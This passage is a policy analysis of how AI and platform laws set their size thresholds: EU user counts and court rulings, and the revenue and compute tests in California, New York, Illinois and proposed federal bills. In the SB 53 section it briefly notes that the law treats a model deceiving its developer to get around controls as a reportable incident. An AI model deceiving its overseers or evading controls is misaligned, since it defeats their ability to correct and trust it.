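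Zalando had also argued that a number is the wrong test and that the Commission should look at how risky a platform is. The court disagreed, reasoning that a marketplace of that size can expose a large part of the population to dangerous or illegal products. Garot observes, however, that the court seemed to accept that some kinds of platform carry more risk than others. Zalando has appealed.

#### The Meta and TikTok fees

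A week later the same court decided two cases about the supervisory fee. The Commission charged a total of €54.8 million in these fees in 2025, according to its *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026). It divides the total among the services partly by their number of users, so a company pays more if it counts its users more generously than its competitors do.

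For the 2023 fees, the Commission bought estimates from two market-research firms, SensorTower and Similarweb, and applied one method to every service, according to the General Court's *TikTok Technology Ltd v European Commission* (2025). It did not rely on the companies' own figures because it could not compare them reliably in the time available. It found that the companies had used different methods and data, with different degrees of precision, and that some had claimed confidentiality.

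TikTok and Meta objected to the method and to the way the Commission had adopted it. The General Court held that the method was an essential part of the fee and that the Commission should have set it out in a delegated act, on which it must first consult national experts, rather than only attaching it to the individual fee decisions. The court rejected the Commission's arguments that a detailed method would need updating every year and might reveal business secrets. It did not object to a common method or to outside estimates.

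The court annulled the decisions but left them in effect temporarily so that the Commission would not have to repay the fees immediately. The Commission has up to 12 months to comply from the day the judgments become final, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release on the two cases, *Digital Services Act* (2025). The Commission appealed the Meta ruling on 20 November 2025 (Digital Policy Alert, *European Commission filed appeal against General Court judgment*) and also appealed the TikTok ruling. The 12 months cannot start while the appeals are pending. By the end of March 2026, eleven cases about the fees were before the EU courts.

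These cases cast doubt on the assumption, in the proposal by Röttger and colleagues, that hosts already have good figures and the authority only needs to add them up. Under the Digital Services Act, the Commission received figures from a couple of dozen large companies and could not compare them, and the proposal would involve hundreds of hosts. Adding up their figures would make sense only if all of them used the same N, the same T and the same rules on bots and shared accounts. Outside estimates would also help the Commission less than they did under the Act. Market researchers can estimate visits to a website or the use of an app, but they cannot see how many requests a hospital's software sends to a model through an API.

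The fee rulings do not apply directly to the AI Act, because they rest on a clause of the Digital Services Act that requires a "detailed" method in a delegated act. Still, a provider could cite them to challenge its designation if the Commission had explained how it counts business users only in the designation decision. The Commission could reduce this risk by amending Annex XIII first.

#### What the published figures reveal

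Many services publish no exact number. The photo site Pexels, for example, states only that it had fewer than 45 million monthly users in the EU between January and June 2026. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether such a service has 2 million users or 44 million, or which services are about to reach the threshold. The General Court mentioned the practice of stating only an upper limit in its rulings and did not criticise it.

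The lack of a method affects companies near the threshold most, since Facebook and TikTok exceed it however users are counted. Brandstätter (2026) writes in *EU platform user-counting rules create legal uncertainty beyond Big Tech* that uncertainty about how to count could decide whether smaller services, and services that combine several functions, come under the Commission's direct supervision.

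Use of a service can also change faster than courts decide cases. The Commission ended its designation of the adult video site Stripchat in May 2025, while the site's challenge to the original designation was still before the General Court. The court upheld that designation on 14 October 2026, more than 16 months after it had ended (Baldari, 2026, *Il Tribunale UE conferma*). Developers often replace an AI model in less time than that, so a provider and the Commission could still be disputing a model's user count after all its users had moved to its successor.

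#### ChatGPT

On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine. It was the first AI chatbot to come under the Act's stricter rules, according to Schumacher's *EU puts ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under stricter rules* (2026). OpenAI itself had declared a user count above the threshold, so the count was not in dispute. The extra duties apply from January 2027, according to the European Commission's *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act*.

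OpenAI's figure was about 159 million monthly users in the EU, averaged over the six months to March 2026. *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) points out that these are the users of ChatGPT's search function, who are only part of its user base. The figure excludes people who use ChatGPT only to draft letters or write code, without searching the web. The Next Web's *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA* describes the 159 million simply as monthly active users.

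It is less clear which parts of ChatGPT the new duties cover. Stan (2026), in *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform*, says the designation applies to the part that retrieves information and not to the chat function. To Vermeulen and Lemoine, the decision does not seem to separate the product's functions. They argue that OpenAI may have to examine the chat function in any case, because the Digital Services Act requires it to assess risks from systems related to the search engine. On their reading, the assessment would cover much of the harm that worried the Joint Research Centre's researchers, because it must include effects on elections and public debate. The EU could then address political bias in its most widely used chatbot without relying on the AI Act's uncertain provisions on reach.

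The figure of 159 million is of limited use for the AI Act itself. ChatGPT runs on several models, which OpenAI changes from time to time, so the figure does not show how many people used any one of them. It also leaves out everyone who uses the same models through other companies' software. To work out a model's users from ChatGPT's, the Commission would need the kind of breakdown that Röttger and colleagues proposed.

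### User counts in California, South Korea and China

Some AI rules outside the EU also depend on the number of users. The table covers California's AI Transparency Act (SB 942) as amended in October 2025, the decree under South Korea's AI Basic Act that took effect in January 2026, and draft rules on human-like AI services that the Cyberspace Administration of China published in December 2025.

| | Who counts | Threshold | Duty |
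|---|---|---|---|
| **California** | Monthly visitors or users of a generative AI system that is open to the public in the state | More than 1 million | Offer a free tool that detects the system's own images, video and audio, and mark such content as AI-generated |
| **South Korea** | Average daily users in the country over the last three months of the previous year | At least 1 million | For a company with no address in South Korea, appoint a representative there |
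| **China (draft)** | Users of a service that imitates a human personality and engages people emotionally | 1 million registered or 100,000 active in a month | Carry out a safety assessment and report it to the provincial authority |

All three use the figure of one million, but South Korea counts daily users, California counts monthly users, and the Chinese draft counts registered users. A service with a million daily users may well have several million monthly users, so South Korea's threshold is considerably higher than California's. The Chinese draft has the lowest threshold, because a companion app with 100,000 regular users also qualifies. Its alternative test of registered users covers apps that many people have joined but few still use. South Korea also has two revenue tests, and a foreign company that meets any one of its three tests needs a representative.

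California's test is the vaguest, because SB 942 does not specify whether the million users must be in California, or what happens if a system passes the mark one month and drops below it the next. The 2025 amendment added duties for large online platforms, which it defined more carefully as platforms with more than two million unique monthly users during the preceding 12 months, but it left the older wording for AI systems unchanged.

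Vague wording does less harm here than it would in the AI Act, because the duties are fairly light and most of them suit any popular service. A company that is unsure of its numbers can label its images or appoint a representative at modest cost. The South Korean and Chinese tests also avoid the hardest part of the European problem because they count the users of a service, whom the company running it can usually identify. SB 942, by contrast, applies to whoever produces the AI system and leaves unclear whether that company must count people who use the system through a licensee's product.

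## The revenue test in California and New York

Companies already track their revenue, so a revenue threshold avoids most of the problems of counting users. California's SB 53 has used one since January 2026. New York and Illinois later adopted the same threshold.

### The compute test comes first

Revenue matters under SB 53 only if a company is a frontier developer. As enacted, *Senate Bill No. 53* (California Legislature, 2025) counts as a frontier developer anyone who has begun to train a frontier model, so a company qualifies as soon as it starts a training run that it intends to take past 10^26 operations, possibly months before it releases anything.

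The total includes later fine-tuning, so a developer can cross the threshold by continuing to train an existing model. Another company's training probably doesn't count, because the definition refers to computing power that "the person has used". Suppose a start-up downloads an open-weight model that took 2 × 10^26 operations to train and fine-tunes it with another 10^24 to run a coding agent. The start-up itself has used only a hundredth of the threshold, so it is probably not a frontier developer, even if the agent earns $3 billion a year. A company that builds an agent on another developer's API is not a frontier developer either.

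### Whose revenue counts

The $500 million test is based on the combined gross revenue of the developer and its affiliates in the preceding calendar year. Gross revenue is income before costs, so a company that loses billions can still meet the test. Revenue from products other than AI and from sales outside California also counts. An affiliate is any person or company that controls the developer, is controlled by it, or has the same controlling owner.

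Suppose two laboratories each earn $20 million a year and train equally capable models, but one is independent and the other belongs to a carmaker with $90 billion in sales. Only the carmaker's laboratory is a large frontier developer, because of its parent's sales. This distinction makes sense if the aim is to find developers that can afford compliance, since the carmaker can pay for a safety team, but it doesn't measure how many people or agents use either model.

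SB 53 does not specify an accounting standard, so a developer that sells through a cloud company's marketplace might count as revenue either the full price customers pay or only its own share. The law also does not define "control", so it is unclear whether a large minority shareholder counts as an affiliate. These questions do not affect the leading developers, which earn many times the threshold, but they could determine whether a start-up with revenue near $500 million exceeds it. Outsiders would find that hard to check, because private American companies generally do not have to publish accounts.

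### The calendar-year delay

Suppose a new developer with no earlier revenue launches an agent product in January 2027 and earns $2 billion from it by the end of December. Its revenue passes $500 million around the end of March if sales are even through the year, or around the end of June if they grow steadily from zero. Either way, the developer stays outside the large tier for all of 2027 because the test uses its 2026 revenue. It becomes a large frontier developer on 1 January 2028, when its agents may have been in use for almost a year.

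SB 53 has no grace period, so the developer must have its safety framework ready on that day, though it can anticipate the date months ahead. The delay mostly affects independent newcomers. If an established technology group launched the same agent, its existing revenue would put it in the large tier from the start. A developer whose sales collapse likewise keeps the heavier duties until the following January.

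Press reports can make a young company look as if it has passed the threshold when it has not, because they often give "annualised" revenue, which is the latest month's revenue multiplied by twelve. If a company's monthly revenue grows by 25% every month and reaches $100 million in December, its annualised revenue is $1.2 billion, but its revenue for the calendar year is about $466 million.

### What the revenue test decides

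| Every frontier developer must | A large frontier developer must also |
|---|---|
| Publish a basic report with each new or substantially modified frontier model, covering such things as its release date, intended uses and restrictions | Add summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators |
| Report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, and tell a suitable authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Send the state summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models |
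| Avoid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk | Write, publish and follow a safety framework, review it every year, and make no misleading statements about its compliance |
| Not silence or punish safety staff who report serious dangers | Give those staff an anonymous internal channel for raising concerns |

The reports on internal use are especially relevant to agents because a developer may use agents based on an unreleased model to write its code or run its experiments, and this work produces no customers or revenue. Large frontier developers send the reports to California's Office of Emergency Services every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose. Smaller frontier developers do not have to send them, no matter how many agents they run.

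Critical safety incidents count even if they occur during internal use, but the definition is narrow. Most of its categories require death, injury or damage on a catastrophic scale. The exception is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk. An agent deleting a customer's database would not normally qualify.

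The revenue test also determines who can face a fine. SB 53 allows civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation, but only against large frontier developers. It sets no penalty for a smaller developer that breaks the law by never publishing its basic report. Safety staff at a developer of any size can sue over retaliation.

### From $100 million to $500 million

SB 53 began as a bill about whistleblowers and a public computing cluster. In early July 2025, its author, Senator Scott Wiener, extended it to require transparency from "the largest AI companies" (*Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*). At that stage the bill identified these companies by compute alone. According to its findings, a threshold of 10^26 operations covered only "highly resourced developers" that spent hundreds of millions of dollars on their models.

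The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection disagreed, and at a hearing on 16 July it proposed that a developer must also have more than $100 million in annual revenue. The amendment would keep the law from overburdening smaller start-ups, according to the committee's analysis for the hearing, *SB 53* (2025). The committee took the figure from a transparency proposal that Anthropic had published nine days earlier. It also deleted the finding about highly resourced developers, which would have made a second test of wealth look redundant.

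The July analysis presents the revenue test as a response to the California working group's criticism of compute thresholds. This is a strange remedy, because one weakness of compute thresholds is that they can miss dangerous models, and adding a revenue test can only exempt more developers. The working group had also advised against general tests of company size.

The July text counted only a developer's own revenue and placed no duties on developers below the revenue threshold. By September the legislature had raised the threshold to $500 million, begun to count affiliates' revenue, and created the lower tier. These changes spared a developer with $300 million in revenue the heavier duties but gave one with $30 million the lighter ones.

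The increase was one of several amendments made "to address opposition concerns", according to the committee's September analysis, also titled *SB 53* (2025). The analysis includes no calculation behind the $500 million figure. Other amendments removed independent audits, which would have started in 2030, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, attributes the weakening of the bill to lobbying by the technology industry.

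The recorded reasons for the revenue test are to ease the burden on start-ups, answer opponents and place stricter duties on "better-resourced" developers. Neither analysis links revenue to the number of people or organisations a model can affect, so treating the revenue threshold as a measure of exposure is an interpretation.

### Arguments over the exemption

The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade associations told the committee that SB 53 should focus on a model's risk rather than its developer's size. They argued that small companies can build models as dangerous as those of large ones, and cited the working group's example of DeepSeek. Their letter overstated the exemption by describing the bill as covering frontier models only if their developers had at least $500 million in revenue. But their main point holds for the safety framework, because a model that can carry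 out a cyberattack is just as dangerous when its developer has little revenue.

Anthropic defended the exemption in its letter of support, although its own revenue was too high to qualify. It argued that smaller companies are less likely to develop powerful models and should not bear unnecessary burdens. The first argument is weak, because the compute test already excludes every company that has not begun an exceptionally large training run. The second is better, but a company that can pay for such a run can usually afford to write a safety framework. The threat of a $1 million penalty for a paperwork error, which the trade associations also criticised, would though be a greater burden for a company with sixty employees than for Google.

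So far the exemption has probably helped very few companies, because few models have been trained with more than 10^26 operations. But analysts project about 30 such models by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. As these models become more common, more of them are likely to come from companies with less than $500 million in revenue, so the exemption could cover many more models without any change in the law.

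Better training methods will let other models fall outside both tiers. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* praises the two thresholds for making the law's scope clear, but warns that a fixed compute figure will become a less accurate measure of the capability it was meant to capture. It estimates that algorithmic efficiency often doubles every 16 months. At that rate, a developer could match today's 10^26-operation model in four years with an eighth of the compute, about 1.25 × 10^25 operations. It would not be a frontier developer, so its revenue would be irrelevant.

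### How New York adopted California's test

The RAISE Act that Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 identified large developers by how much they had spent on computing, with no revenue test. In March 2026, Hochul signed an amendment, S.8828, that replaced this spending test with California's definitions.

| | New York, December 2025 | New York, as amended | California |
|---|---|---|---|
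| **Frontier model** | More than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million in compute costs | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^26 operations |
| **Models distilled from a frontier model** | Covered if compute costs exceed $5 million | No separate rule | No separate rule |
| **Test of developer size** | More than $100 million spent in total on compute for training frontier models | More than $500 million in group revenue in the preceding calendar year | Same as New York's amended test |
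| **Deadline for incident reports** | 72 hours | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| **Maximum penalty** | $10 million, then $30 million for repeat violations | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | $1 million |

The original test had no calendar-year delay because it counted total spending on training, which comes before release. Once a developer's total passed $100 million, it could not drop below that amount. The developer in the example above had no revenue until its agent went on sale, but it would have been covered at launch if it had spent more than $100 million on training. Under the amended test, it has only the lighter duties for its first year.

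The amendment also removed New York's rule on distillation, in which a developer trains a new model on the outputs of a stronger one. The new model can gain much of the stronger model's ability at a fraction of the cost. If a company uses 3 × 10^24 operations to distil a frontier model, the new model is probably not a frontier model under the amended law, however capable it is. Even a large frontier developer can leave such a model out of its safety framework, which covers only its frontier models. Developers of agents have a strong reason to use smaller, cheaper models like these, because one task can require hundreds of model calls.

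The amendment broadened the law in one respect. It added lighter duties for frontier developers below the revenue threshold and removed the cost condition, which would have excluded more and more models as computing became cheaper. For example, if a chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second and rents for $2 an hour, a training run of 10^26 operations costs about $139 million, enough to meet the original condition. If the rental price halves, the same run costs about $69 million and no longer meets it.

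Some legal summaries still mix the original and amended versions of New York's law. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) attributes both the $500 million revenue test and the $100 million compute-cost test to New York. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* calls the three states' thresholds "materially identical", which fits the amended law.

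New York differs from California mainly in how it supervises developers. Unlike California, it requires registration. Its registration portal opened on 10 November 2026, and developers including OpenAI and Anthropic must register by 1 January 2027, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026).

### Illinois SB 315

Illinois became the third state with this test on 6 July 2026, when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) reports that the law defines large frontier developers by the same $500 million in annual gross revenue, and that the state's emergency management agency will administer it in consultation with the attorney general. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but many of its main duties begin only in 2028, according to Greenberg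 Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

The revenue test has greater consequences in Illinois than in California or New York. Illinois requires large frontier developers to undergo independent safety audits every year, and the other two states do not, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The audits resemble those that California's legislature removed from SB 53 when it raised the threshold. A frontier developer with $450 million in revenue avoids them, even if its model is more capable than its larger competitors' models.

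Illinois's law, like California's, counts the revenue of the developer and its affiliates, so a large company's frontier model can be covered before it earns anything. Capitol News Illinois incorrectly describes the law as applying to models that generate more than $500 million in annual revenue.

### Which developers are covered now

OpenAI and Anthropic clearly meet the test. Both earned billions of dollars in 2025, the year whose revenue determines coverage in 2026, and Chip Dispatch lists both among the developers that must register in New York. There is no official public list of large frontier developers, and SB 53 does not require companies to declare that they are covered, so identifying others requires inference.

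Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon all earn far more than $500 million, so their status depends only on whether they have begun training a model using more than 10^26 operations. Google almost certainly has, since its leading models compete with those of OpenAI and Anthropic. The other three are harder to judge from outside because companies rarely publish how much compute they use.

Foreign developers can also qualify. Crowell & Moring argues that the three laws apply to any developer whose models are accessible to users in those states. The Chinese company Alibaba, which develops the Qwen models, easily meets the revenue test through its e-commerce business, so it would be a large frontier developer if it had trained a model above the compute threshold. A smaller Chinese developer with an equally capable model might have only the lighter duties. New York's registration system should help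 the state's regulators see which companies are covered, although a company that wrongly believes it is exempt may not register.

### California's review of the definitions

The first report from the yearly review of SB 53's definitions is due to the Legislature by 1 January 2027. The California Department of Technology accepted public comments until 1 June 2026. The state's page for the report, *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, lists the due date but no filed report, and no recommendation was publicly known in early December 2026.

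The department can propose new criteria as well as new figures. The September committee analysis mentions model capabilities as a possible criterion. But because the large tier is meant for "well-resourced" developers, a measure of wealth or spending would replace revenue more naturally than a count of users or agents would. The department must also follow a federal definition where it is consistent with SB 53's purposes, so if Congress passed the proposed FRONTIER Act, its test of development spending could influence California's test.

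Only the Legislature can change the definitions. Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* notes that earlier drafts would have let the Attorney General do so by regulation. The enacted law also omits the July version's requirement that the Attorney General send the Legislature a proposal after finding that less well-resourced developers might create substantial catastrophic risk.

Which companies the law should cover remains an open question in California. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), written for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, lists it among the choices that will shape the state's approach for years. On 18 November 2026, separately from the department's review, Governor Newsom released recommendations that include baseline safety standards for "all AI companies" and independent testing throughout a model's development and use. The announcement, *Governor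 Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026), does not mention the $500 million revenue threshold. If the Legislature applied the standards to every AI company, frontier developers below that threshold would have to meet them too.

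## Revenue compared with spending on AI development

An AI laboratory has to hire researchers, rent computers and train a model before it has anything to sell, and some laboratories then give the model away. A revenue test can therefore miss a developer that a spending test would catch. The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in July 2026, combines the two tests.

### Laboratories with little or no income

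Safe Superintelligence, which OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever co-founded in 2024, plans to sell nothing until it has built a safe superintelligent system. Reuters reported in September 2024 that the company had raised $1 billion, and the Financial Times reported another $2 billion in April 2025. It had no product and no sales. At the end of 2025 it had still not released a model or disclosed how much compute it used, so outsiders could not tell whether it had begun a training run above 10^26 operations. At the rental price of $2 per chip-hour used in the New York example, such a run costs about $139 million, so $3 billion would pay for more than 20.

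If the company did start such a run, it would have only the lighter duties under California's SB 53. Even these would require little of it until it released a model, because that is when a developer publishes its transparency report.

Two other start-ups were in a similar position in 2025. Thinking Machines Lab, led by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, announced $2 billion in funding in July. Its first product, in October, was a service for fine-tuning other developers' open-weight models. Reflection AI announced $2 billion in October to build open-weight models. Neither published its revenue or was known to have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations by the end of that year. The gap in the revenue test was therefore still mostly a future problem, but all three companies had raised enough money to train a model above that threshold.

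### Open-weight models and missing income

The developer of an open-weight model earns money only from customers who choose its own service or pay it for a licence or support. If a cloud company runs the model for 10,000 businesses, those businesses pay the cloud company. A regulator could still count the model's users by asking the companies that host it, but the hosts' income would still not be the developer's revenue.

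The Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025 under a free licence that lets anyone run it, modify it and sell access to it. A few weeks later, DeepSeek reported that it would have earned $562,027 in one day, or about $205 million over a year, if it had charged R1's full price for everything its own service processed. It said its real income was much lower because its app and website were free and it gave discounts. Even the theoretical figure is well below a $500 million revenue threshold, and it leaves out all use of the model on other companies' servers.

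R1 would not have made DeepSeek a frontier developer anyway. It builds on the V3 model, which uses 37 billion parameters for each token (a word or part of a word) and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. Multiplying these two numbers together and then by six, a common rule of thumb for estimating training compute, gives about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, or about a thirtieth of the American threshold.

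DeepSeek's costs also show how much a spending figure depends on what it includes. The company put the cost of V3's final training run at $5.6 million, excluding earlier research and experiments. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepSeek's servers had cost more than $1 billion, though DeepSeek shared some of its computing resources with High-Flyer, the hedge fund that owns it.

### Income from the rest of the group

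A laboratory with low sales can still exceed a revenue threshold if the law counts the revenue of its whole corporate group. Bloomberg reported in June 2025 that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, expected revenue of about $500 million that year and cash losses of about $13 billion. Musk disputed the report. The research group Epoch AI estimates that training xAI's Grok 3 took more than 10^26 operations, which would make xAI a frontier developer under SB 53. xAI's own sales might have been just above or just below the law's revenue threshold, but it had merged with the social network X, whose advertising income put the combined company over the threshold. SpaceX, which bought xAI in February 2026, earns many times that amount.

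Meta is a similar case among open-weight developers. Most companies could use its Llama models for free, while Meta earned $164.5 billion in 2024, nearly all of it from advertising. Meta reported that the largest Llama 3.1 model took 3.8 × 10^25 operations to train, which is below the American threshold. If Meta trained a model above that threshold, its advertising revenue would subject it to the heavier duties. Those duties would be sensible for a widely used model, but advertising revenue doesn't measure how widely the model is used.

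The same rule works badly for a corporate group that makes most of its money outside AI and has a small AI unit. The carmaker's laboratory in the California example has the same duties as OpenAI, although it earns only $20 million a year. This error is still rare, because few companies train models of that size and most that do are serious competitors at the frontier. The error will become more common as such training becomes cheaper.

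### The case for regulating by developer

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan (2025) argue that a law on frontier AI should apply to large developers, not to particular models or uses. Ball wrote it for the Carnegie Endowment before he joined the White House science office, and Ramakrishnan teaches law at Yale.

They begin with the weaknesses of training compute. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason before it answers, and a much smaller version, o1-mini. o1-mini beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics, although it almost certainly took less than 10^26 operations to train. Caputo (2025) similarly warns that rules based on ever larger pretraining runs will have serious problems if developers stop relying on such runs.

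Training compute is also increasingly hard to define. Lawmakers have to decide whether it includes the computing used to generate synthetic training data, repeat part of a failed run, or continue training a model after release. States may decide differently, and developers can look for interpretations that keep a model just below the threshold.

Ball and Ramakrishnan also argue that many risks come from what a company does rather than from any one model. A company may let a foreign government steal a valuable training method, or fail to notice an employee sabotaging its safety systems. It may also run dozens of small models as a team of agents. Ball and Ramakrishnan see no reason to assume that such a team is less dangerous than one large model just because each small model took less compute to train.

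They compare AI with banking. A pharmaceutical company can test a drug before selling it, and what the company does afterwards does not usually make the pills more dangerous. A bank's products, however, can become risky overnight if its internal controls fail. For this reason American law regulates drugs largely product by product but often regulates banks as institutions. A widely used AI system is more like a bank's product, because the developer keeps changing it and attackers keep finding new ways to manipulate it.

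Their sample wording would cover any developer that spent more than $1 billion on research and development of broadly capable models in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one. Counting planned spending removes the delay in California's test, because a developer would be covered in the year it first spends the money. It also makes coverage harder for outsiders to check, because a developer can keep its budget secret or change it late in the year.

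A high threshold would spare start-ups and let a small regulator concentrate on a few companies. Ball and Ramakrishnan also expect it to need fewer updates than a compute threshold, because the leading companies and their budgets change more slowly than their models. Their reasoning is plausible for the companies but less so for the budgets. A year after the paper, the FRONTIER Act set its highest spending threshold at $10 billion over three years.

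### Objections to a spending test

A developer could divide its spending among several companies so that none of them reaches $1 billion. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that American law already has ways to deal with this, such as the banking rules that treat companies under common control as one. They add that so few companies work at the frontier that a sham would be obvious. This is a good answer to a developer that splits itself up on paper, but it is less helpful with genuine partnerships. If a cloud company pays for the computers and a separate laboratory provides the researchers, for example, a law would still have to say whose spending that is.

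A more serious objection is that developers with modest budgets may come to build models with dangerous abilities. If a model well behind the frontier could help someone make a biological weapon, a law that covers only the biggest spenders would miss it. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept this, but reply that the largest developers would still pose distinctive risks and need their own rules. They also suggest making critical infrastructure more resilient, though they admit that they have no very good answer for models behind the frontier. Their reply therefore supports a spending test for the strictest duties, but not as the only test of whether the law covers a developer.

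Spending also differs from exposure, because a laboratory can spend billions on a model that nobody outside the company ever uses. Spending is therefore a better guide than revenue to possible risks inside the laboratory, but a poor guide to how many people or businesses a released model affects.

### How the federal bills changed

In June 2026, U.S. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a discussion draft of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, which set two revenue thresholds. FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that a company needed more than $50 million in gross revenue to be a frontier developer, whereas the state laws have no such minimum. According to a news report on ArcaMax, a frontier developer became a large frontier developer if its gross revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year.

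Under that draft, a laboratory without sales would have had none of the duties for frontier developers, no matter what models it had trained. The draft would also have overridden, for three years, state laws aimed at the development of AI models, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office. The laboratory could then have lost its lighter duties in California and New York and gained no federal ones. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal framework proposed so far, but thought it would do more harm than good as written because it overrode so much state law.

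Seven weeks later Obernolte, Trahan and four colleagues introduced the part on frontier models as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act. The Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026) presents it as a national, risk-based framework. The bill went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). The bill has three tiers, each adding duties to those of the tier below. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* describes the tiers as follows.

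| Tier | Test | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| **Frontier developer** | Has trained a model above 10^26 operations, or begun to | Publish a report with each new or substantially modified frontier model, and report critical safety incidents |
| **Large frontier developer** | Over 36 months, more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in development spending | Publish and follow a safety framework, register, pay for an independent audit every year, and report catastrophic risks, including those from internal use |
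| **Very large frontier developer** | Over 36 months, more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in development spending | Submit to continuing assessment by a licensed independent verification organisation |

The lowest tier no longer has a revenue test. The Secretary of Commerce could also suspend the development or use of a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk, and this power would apply to frontier developers of any size.

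The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines development spending as money for developing, training, fine-tuning, modifying, securing or evaluating AI. The definition disregards accounting and tax treatment, so a company cannot change the total by spreading the cost of its computers over several years in its accounts. The definition does not mention the cost of running finished models for customers, so a developer's total would not rise just because its customers ran more agents. The cost of agents doing AI research inside the company would probably count, however.

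The definition covers all AI, whereas Ball and Ramakrishnan's covers only work on broadly capable models. A carmaker's spending on self-driving software could therefore push its language-model unit over $1 billion. The definition of an affiliate seems narrower than intended. All three of its categories mention control "through an intermediary", so on a literal reading a parent that directly owns a laboratory is not the laboratory's affiliate. Courts might not read the wording literally, but it could let a group leave out the parent's revenue and spending.

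### Monthly tests instead of a calendar year

The FRONTIER Act would check both figures on the first day of every month, looking back 36 months. A developer would reach the large tier by spending an average of about $28 million a month, and the top tier by spending ten times that, if it also had enough revenue.

The effect is clearest for the developer from the California example, which launches an agent product in January 2027 and earns $2 billion by the end of December. Suppose it has already spent $1 billion and the FRONTIER Act has been in force for more than a year. If its sales are spread evenly over the year, its revenue passes $50 million in January, and it becomes a large frontier developer on 1 February. It must then publish its safety framework within 90 days, by 2 May. Under SB 53 it would have had until 1 January 2028, eight months later.

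The 36-month window also keeps developers in the large tier after they cut spending. If a company spends $1.2 billion in one year and then stops developing AI, that money counts until it falls outside the window. This is useful if the company's agents are still running, but the duties may end while people are still using the model.

### Thresholds that regulators could only raise

Under the July bill, a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security could raise the compute, revenue and spending thresholds but not lower them. The official would have to review them at least every two years and set each one at the level that best covers developers whose activities present catastrophic risk. The factors to consider include advances in algorithms and hardware.

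Some of these factors would be reasons to lower a threshold. Better algorithms, for example, let a developer build an equally dangerous model with less compute and less money, whereas inflation is a reason to raise the threshold because it makes $1 billion buy less. Even if the Under Secretary concluded that $600 million was now the right level, only Congress could set it there. Barring the Under Secretary from lowering the threshold protects small companies from a regulator that keeps extending its reach, but it rests on the assumption that dangerous models will become more expensive to build.

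### The proposals of late 2026

In October 2026, Anthropic circulated its own draft of a federal bill, which classified models above 10^25 operations as frontier models. The investor David Sacks objected that the bill would eventually cover start-ups far behind the leading companies, according to *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (24/7 Wall St., 2026). In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) criticized the draft as much weaker than the FRONTIER Act. The two criticisms are compatible, since a law can cover many companies while imposing only light requirements on each.

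Three further proposals followed. Trahan revised the FRONTIER Act, without Obernolte as a formal sponsor. Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to a press release carried by Targeted News Service. Two weeks earlier, Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer had released an outline of the SAFE AI Act. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), their announcement, refers to frontier laboratories but gives no revenue, spending or user threshold.

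*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the powers in the three proposals but gives no size thresholds for any of them. The $1 billion and $10 billion figures come from the July version of the FRONTIER Act and may not apply to the later proposals.

The choice of threshold would matter more under some of the new powers. The MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model, so a developer just below its threshold would avoid needing a licence, not just paperwork. Hashim, Irwin and Ford explain that the SAFE AI Act would let the government require limits on the inputs to frontier development. A regulator enforcing these limits would already need regular figures on compute or spending, and could use them to decide which companies to cover.

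None of the three would override stronger state laws. If one of them passed in that form, a developer could be large under California's revenue test and small under a federal one, and would have to comply with both laws.

### Four developers compared

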